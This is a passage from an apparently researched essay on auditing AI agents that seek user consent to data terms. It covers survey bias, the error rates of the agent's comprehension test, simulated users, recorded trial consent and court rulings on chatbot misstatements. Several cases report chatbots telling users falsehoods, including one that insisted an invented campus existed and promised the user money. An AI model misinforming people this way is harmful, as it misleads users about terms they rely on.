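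People who don't reply are a bigger problem. Suppose the auditor invites 3,000 people, 900 take part, and 70% of those understand. If only half of the other 2,100 understand, the true figure is (630 + 1,050) ÷ 3,000, or 56%. The calculated margin of error would still be 3 points, although the estimate is off by 14 points. Paying people for their time would help. The agent's log also helps, because it has a test score for almost everyone. If people who declined the interview scored lower on the agent's test than those who took part, the auditor's figure is probably too high.

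### What the agent's marks hide

Suppose 1,000 users take the agent's test and 600 of them understand the terms. The test passes 95% of those who understand and 20% of those who don't, so 570 + 80 = 650 users pass. Of those 650, 80 (12%) did not understand. The company would see a pass rate of 65%, close to the 60% who understood, and would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The same test does worse when fewer people understand the explanation:

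| Users who understand, out of 1,000 | Users who pass | Passed without understanding | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 875 | 20 | 2% |
| 600 | 650 | 80 | 12% |
| 300 | 425 | 140 | 33% |

A company could therefore validate its test on English speakers, who understand the terms well, and then use it in a language with a poor translation, where a third of the users who pass don't understand the terms. Starting from the middle row, the company could reduce this share from 12% to 5% by making the test stricter, so that it passes only 7.5% of those who don't understand, or by improving the explanation until 800 people understand it. Improving the explanation is better for users because it leaves fewer of them confused.

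An audit can measure the test's error rates by interviewing some people who passed and some who failed. The company can then use those rates and its log to estimate how many people understood. For example, if 95% of people who understand pass, 20% of people who don't understand pass, and 65% pass overall, the share who understood is (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20), or 60%. This works only while the first two rates stay the same, and it can't identify the 80 in every 1,000 users who passed without understanding. The auditor's markers will also make mistakes. If they use the same language model as the company, they may make the same mistakes, and the audit would confirm them.

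### Simulated users, transcripts and second thoughts

A company can interview users only after the agent has talked to them, but it can test the agent with simulated users before launch. It instructs a second language model to play a user with a specific misunderstanding, such as believing that deleting a chat also deletes what the assistant remembers from it. Because the testers know what the simulated user misunderstands, they can count how often the agent wrongly judges that the user understood. They should also include simulated users who understand the terms but express themselves clumsily.

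Simulated users don't always stick to their role. In Meyer and colleagues' billing-line tests, simulated callers skipped requests, supplied figures they were meant to ask for, or hung up while waiting. The team had to exclude 402 of 4,200 calls, 305 of them because of the caller's behaviour. In a consent test, a simulated user who is meant to misunderstand but answers correctly makes the agent look worse than it is, because the agent rightly passes someone whom the testers expect to fail. Results also vary between attempts. For the median system, 45 of the 100 tasks had both a success and a failure among three attempts, so testers should run each simulated user several times. They should also test voice agents in noisy rooms, because a television in the background cut the share of successful calls from 38.7% to 8.6%.

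The main limit of this check is that it covers only misunderstandings somebody thought to plant. It would probably have missed the South African volunteer's belief about false-positive HIV tests.

Reviewing transcripts can catch the agent's faults, such as a false statement, a missing key point, or a request that plays on a user's fears. It can't show what the user was thinking or whether she had handed the phone to someone else. With a voice agent, speech recognition software produces the transcript and can get words wrong, so reviewers also need to listen to recordings of at least some calls.

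A third check is to have someone with no stake in the decision explain the terms fully, then count how many people change their minds. In an experiment on cookie dialogs, Machuletz (2019) reminded people of the choice they had made. Those who had seen one version of the dialog regretted their choice more often than a control group and thought the dialog more deceptive. So whether people regret or change their decisions can help distinguish a fair request from an unfair one.

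The auditor needs a comparison group here too, because some people change their minds whenever anyone asks twice. If 9% switch after a full explanation and 4% of a second random group switch when asked again without one, the explanation accounts for about 5 percentage points. Even this will understate the problem, because people often stick with a choice they were steered into, as Salvi and colleagues' experiment with books showed. People who misunderstood the terms but don't mind them won't switch either, even though they didn't know what they were permitting when they said yes.

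### What earlier checks on consent found

India has gone furthest in recording consent. After a Supreme Court directive in October 2013, the drug regulator ordered researchers to film the consent process for every participant in every clinical trial. The industry protested. According to *Regulatory developments in the conduct of clinical trials in India*, an amendment in July 2015 narrowed the rule to vulnerable participants in trials of new drugs, and required only audio recording in trials of HIV and leprosy drugs.

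*A Retrospective Study of Ethics Committee Monitoring Checklists* (Shetty, Tripathi and colleagues, 2023) reports on an ethics committee in Mumbai that checked 85 of these recordings, from seven drug-company trials, against a checklist. In 44%, nobody had checked whether the participant understood, although the guidelines require it. Required information was missing from 49, most often about how the researchers would share the participant's data. The sound was unclear in 22, and the picture was upside down in 15. Four participants read the form in two minutes and signed it without any conversation with the investigator.

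Staff did not always follow the rules even when they were being recorded, but the recordings let the committee find this out. The findings come from one hospital and are about a decade old. The committee judged only what staff did and did not interview participants. In one trial, staff read the entire information sheet to women, who asked nothing. Shetty and colleagues point out that the women may have understood everything or been too inhibited to speak, and a recording can't show which.

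Recording may itself improve consent. Shetty and colleagues cite a study at the same hospital in which 21 people who had given recorded consent scored higher on a test than 17 who had given only written consent, though the sample was tiny. Researchers have made little use of the recordings since. *What empirical research has been undertaken on the ethics of clinical research*, a review of Indian studies, found only one that used them.

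Privacy regulators have inspected consent screens on a much larger scale. In a "sweep" by the Global Privacy Enforcement Network (2024), 26 authorities examined 1,010 websites and apps. According to Digital Policy Alert, they found at least one deceptive design pattern in 97% of them, including confusing privacy policies and obstacles to choosing the more private option. This is strong evidence that such designs are common, but the officials did not measure what users understood. Conversations are also harder to inspect than screens because they differ between users. To sweep chatbots, officials would have to hold many conversations with each one, posing as users with different worries.

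In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered 21 questions about each consent form, such as whether outside researchers could use the data. In earlier tests, the model took about two minutes per form, compared with seven for a person. On a validation set of 488 forms, 89.6% of its answers were correct.

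Despite that average, the model usually missed unusual restrictions on how researchers could reuse the data, noticing them in only 10 of the 108 forms that had one. It answered this question correctly for about 71% of all the forms, while always answering "no restriction" would have been correct for about 78%. Accuracy also varied by country. The model answered every question correctly for 32 of 39 Polish forms, but for only 6 of 51 Korean forms and 1 of 15 Japanese ones.

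Newer models than GPT-4.1 might do better, but the weakness matters for auditing because a reviewer of consent transcripts is also looking for rare sentences, such as a false promise to delete a bank statement on request. Before relying on a model for this, an auditor should hide known errors among real transcripts in each language and count how many the model finds.

### Recordings, new versions and approval

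An audit creates its own privacy risks, because people often discuss debts or illnesses while deciding whether to agree. In 19 of the Mumbai recordings, staff did not protect the participant's privacy, and the people in the room included neighbours, relatives and other patients. In 36, nobody asked on camera for permission to record. In a study cited by Shetty and colleagues, 39% of people refused recorded consent.

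An auditor can limit the risk by taking only the part of the conversation about consent, with the name removed, and deleting it after marking. But deleting everything would make some errors impossible to correct. The Botswana researchers could re-mark the faulty question about the liver only because they still had people's answers. A reasonable compromise is to keep the test answers for as long as the company relies on the consent and delete the rest after the audit. If someone refused the data terms, the company should not keep her chat for the audit, but the auditor can interview her if she agrees.

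An audit result also goes out of date. The company may replace the model or rewrite its instructions a week after the audit, and the new version may explain the terms differently or mark users' answers more generously. Repeating the full audit each time would be too slow. Instead, the company could test every new version on the same simulated users, while the auditor interviews 75 people a month rather than 900 once a year. Each month's figure would have a margin of error of about 10 points. A fall in the share of users who understood from 70% to 50% would probably show up within a month, while a fall to 65% might take most of a year to detect.

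In research, this supervision would naturally fall to ethics boards, but they are used to approving a fixed text. Giorgi and colleagues conclude that the field lacks guidance on how boards should oversee dialogue that a model generates, and note that some researchers doubt whether boards are the right body for this, because they have a limited scope and focus on risks to individuals.

A board could still approve much of the process in advance: the key points, the exact wording of the request, the questions and the pass mark. It could also require researchers to stop using the agent if, say, more than one in ten of those who consented misunderstood an essential point. Allen and colleagues propose that boards audit a random sample of transcripts, and this rule would also require someone to ask the volunteers what they understood.

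### Who orders the audit, and who pays

An ethics board can make an audit a condition of approving a trial, and the trial's sponsor can pay for it. No such board reviews a company's data terms. The nearest equivalent is a regulator, such as Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a firm is as responsible for its AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. The firm must set up the agent to obtain any consents that consumer law requires, test it, and have someone with suitable experience review its conversations regularly. A firm that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. But the CMA leaves the checking to the firm and doesn't ask for evidence of what customers understood.

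A data protection authority investigating whether a company obtained valid consent could ask for evidence that users understood what they agreed to. A good audit would be better evidence than the company's log, so companies have some reason to commission one voluntarily.

The cost of an audit is modest for a large company. If each of 900 interviews takes 15 minutes and two people each spend ten minutes marking it, the audit takes 525 hours, or about three months for one full-time employee. That would be a heavy burden for a start-up with a recipe chatbot, so regulators could require audits only of agents that handle money or health data or have very many users.

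The company should pay for the audit, since it benefits from the consent, but it should not choose the auditor. An auditor that depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to overstate how well users understood, and so does the company. The regulator could assign auditors from an approved list. Universities and consumer groups could also do audits, and might be better at reaching people who don't normally answer surveys.

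### When the agent misinforms someone

Some audits will find that the agent told people something false. The best-known ruling on such a mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, and awarded $650.88 in damages.

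The chatbot's reply had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. By the same reasoning, a provider whose agent misinforms Daniel about deletion could not excuse itself by having linked to the full terms. Moffatt also had a screenshot. Someone who consents by voice has no such record unless the provider sends one, so the provider should send each user a copy of the conversation.

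In May 2026 a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, held a cosmetic clinic responsible after its chatbot falsely told visitors that the clinic's two directors were specialists in plastic surgery. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that its contractor had trained it only on the clinic's own texts, which contained no such claim. The court reasoned that the clinic controlled how the chatbot communicated, since it had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a word filter. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The ruling suggests that a provider may be liable if its consent agent misstates the terms, even when the agent draws only on accurate ones.

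In the same year, a Munich court held Google liable for false statements about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that the judges rejected the defence that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, also discusses earlier rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg. He sees German courts converging, under different laws, on the view that companies are responsible for what their systems tell the public.

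By contrast, China's Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim against an AI provider in January 2026, and neither side appealed. In 2025 the provider's app had invented a university campus, insisted that it existed, and promised to pay the user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the court did not treat the chatbot's promise as the company's own, and that under Chinese law a provider is liable for an error only if the provider was at fault. So far, providers that warn users clearly and take reasonable technical precautions have defended themselves successfully.

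The facts explain part of the difference. The Chinese app was answering a general question about somebody else's campus, while Air Canada's chatbot was describing Air Canada's own policy. An agent that asks for consent to its provider's terms is much closer to Air Canada's chatbot, and the provider can easily check the agent's answers against its own practices.

In the United States, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no decided case of this kind as of June. A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. DLA Piper suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may amount to strict liability, meaning liability without fault, but the Canadian one rested on a lack of reasonable care. A provider in Canada that had audited its agent and corrected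 the problems it found would therefore have a better defence than one that had never audited it.

None of these cases concerned consent, where the loss is harder to measure in money. Moffatt could calculate the loss by subtracting one fare from another, but Daniel would struggle to put a figure on the harm from a company keeping his bank statement ninety days longer than he expected. Few people in his position would sue. In the Hamm case, though, a consumer association sued and won without showing that any patient had lost money. The chatbot had given the false answers to three short questions that anyone could have typed into the clinic's website.
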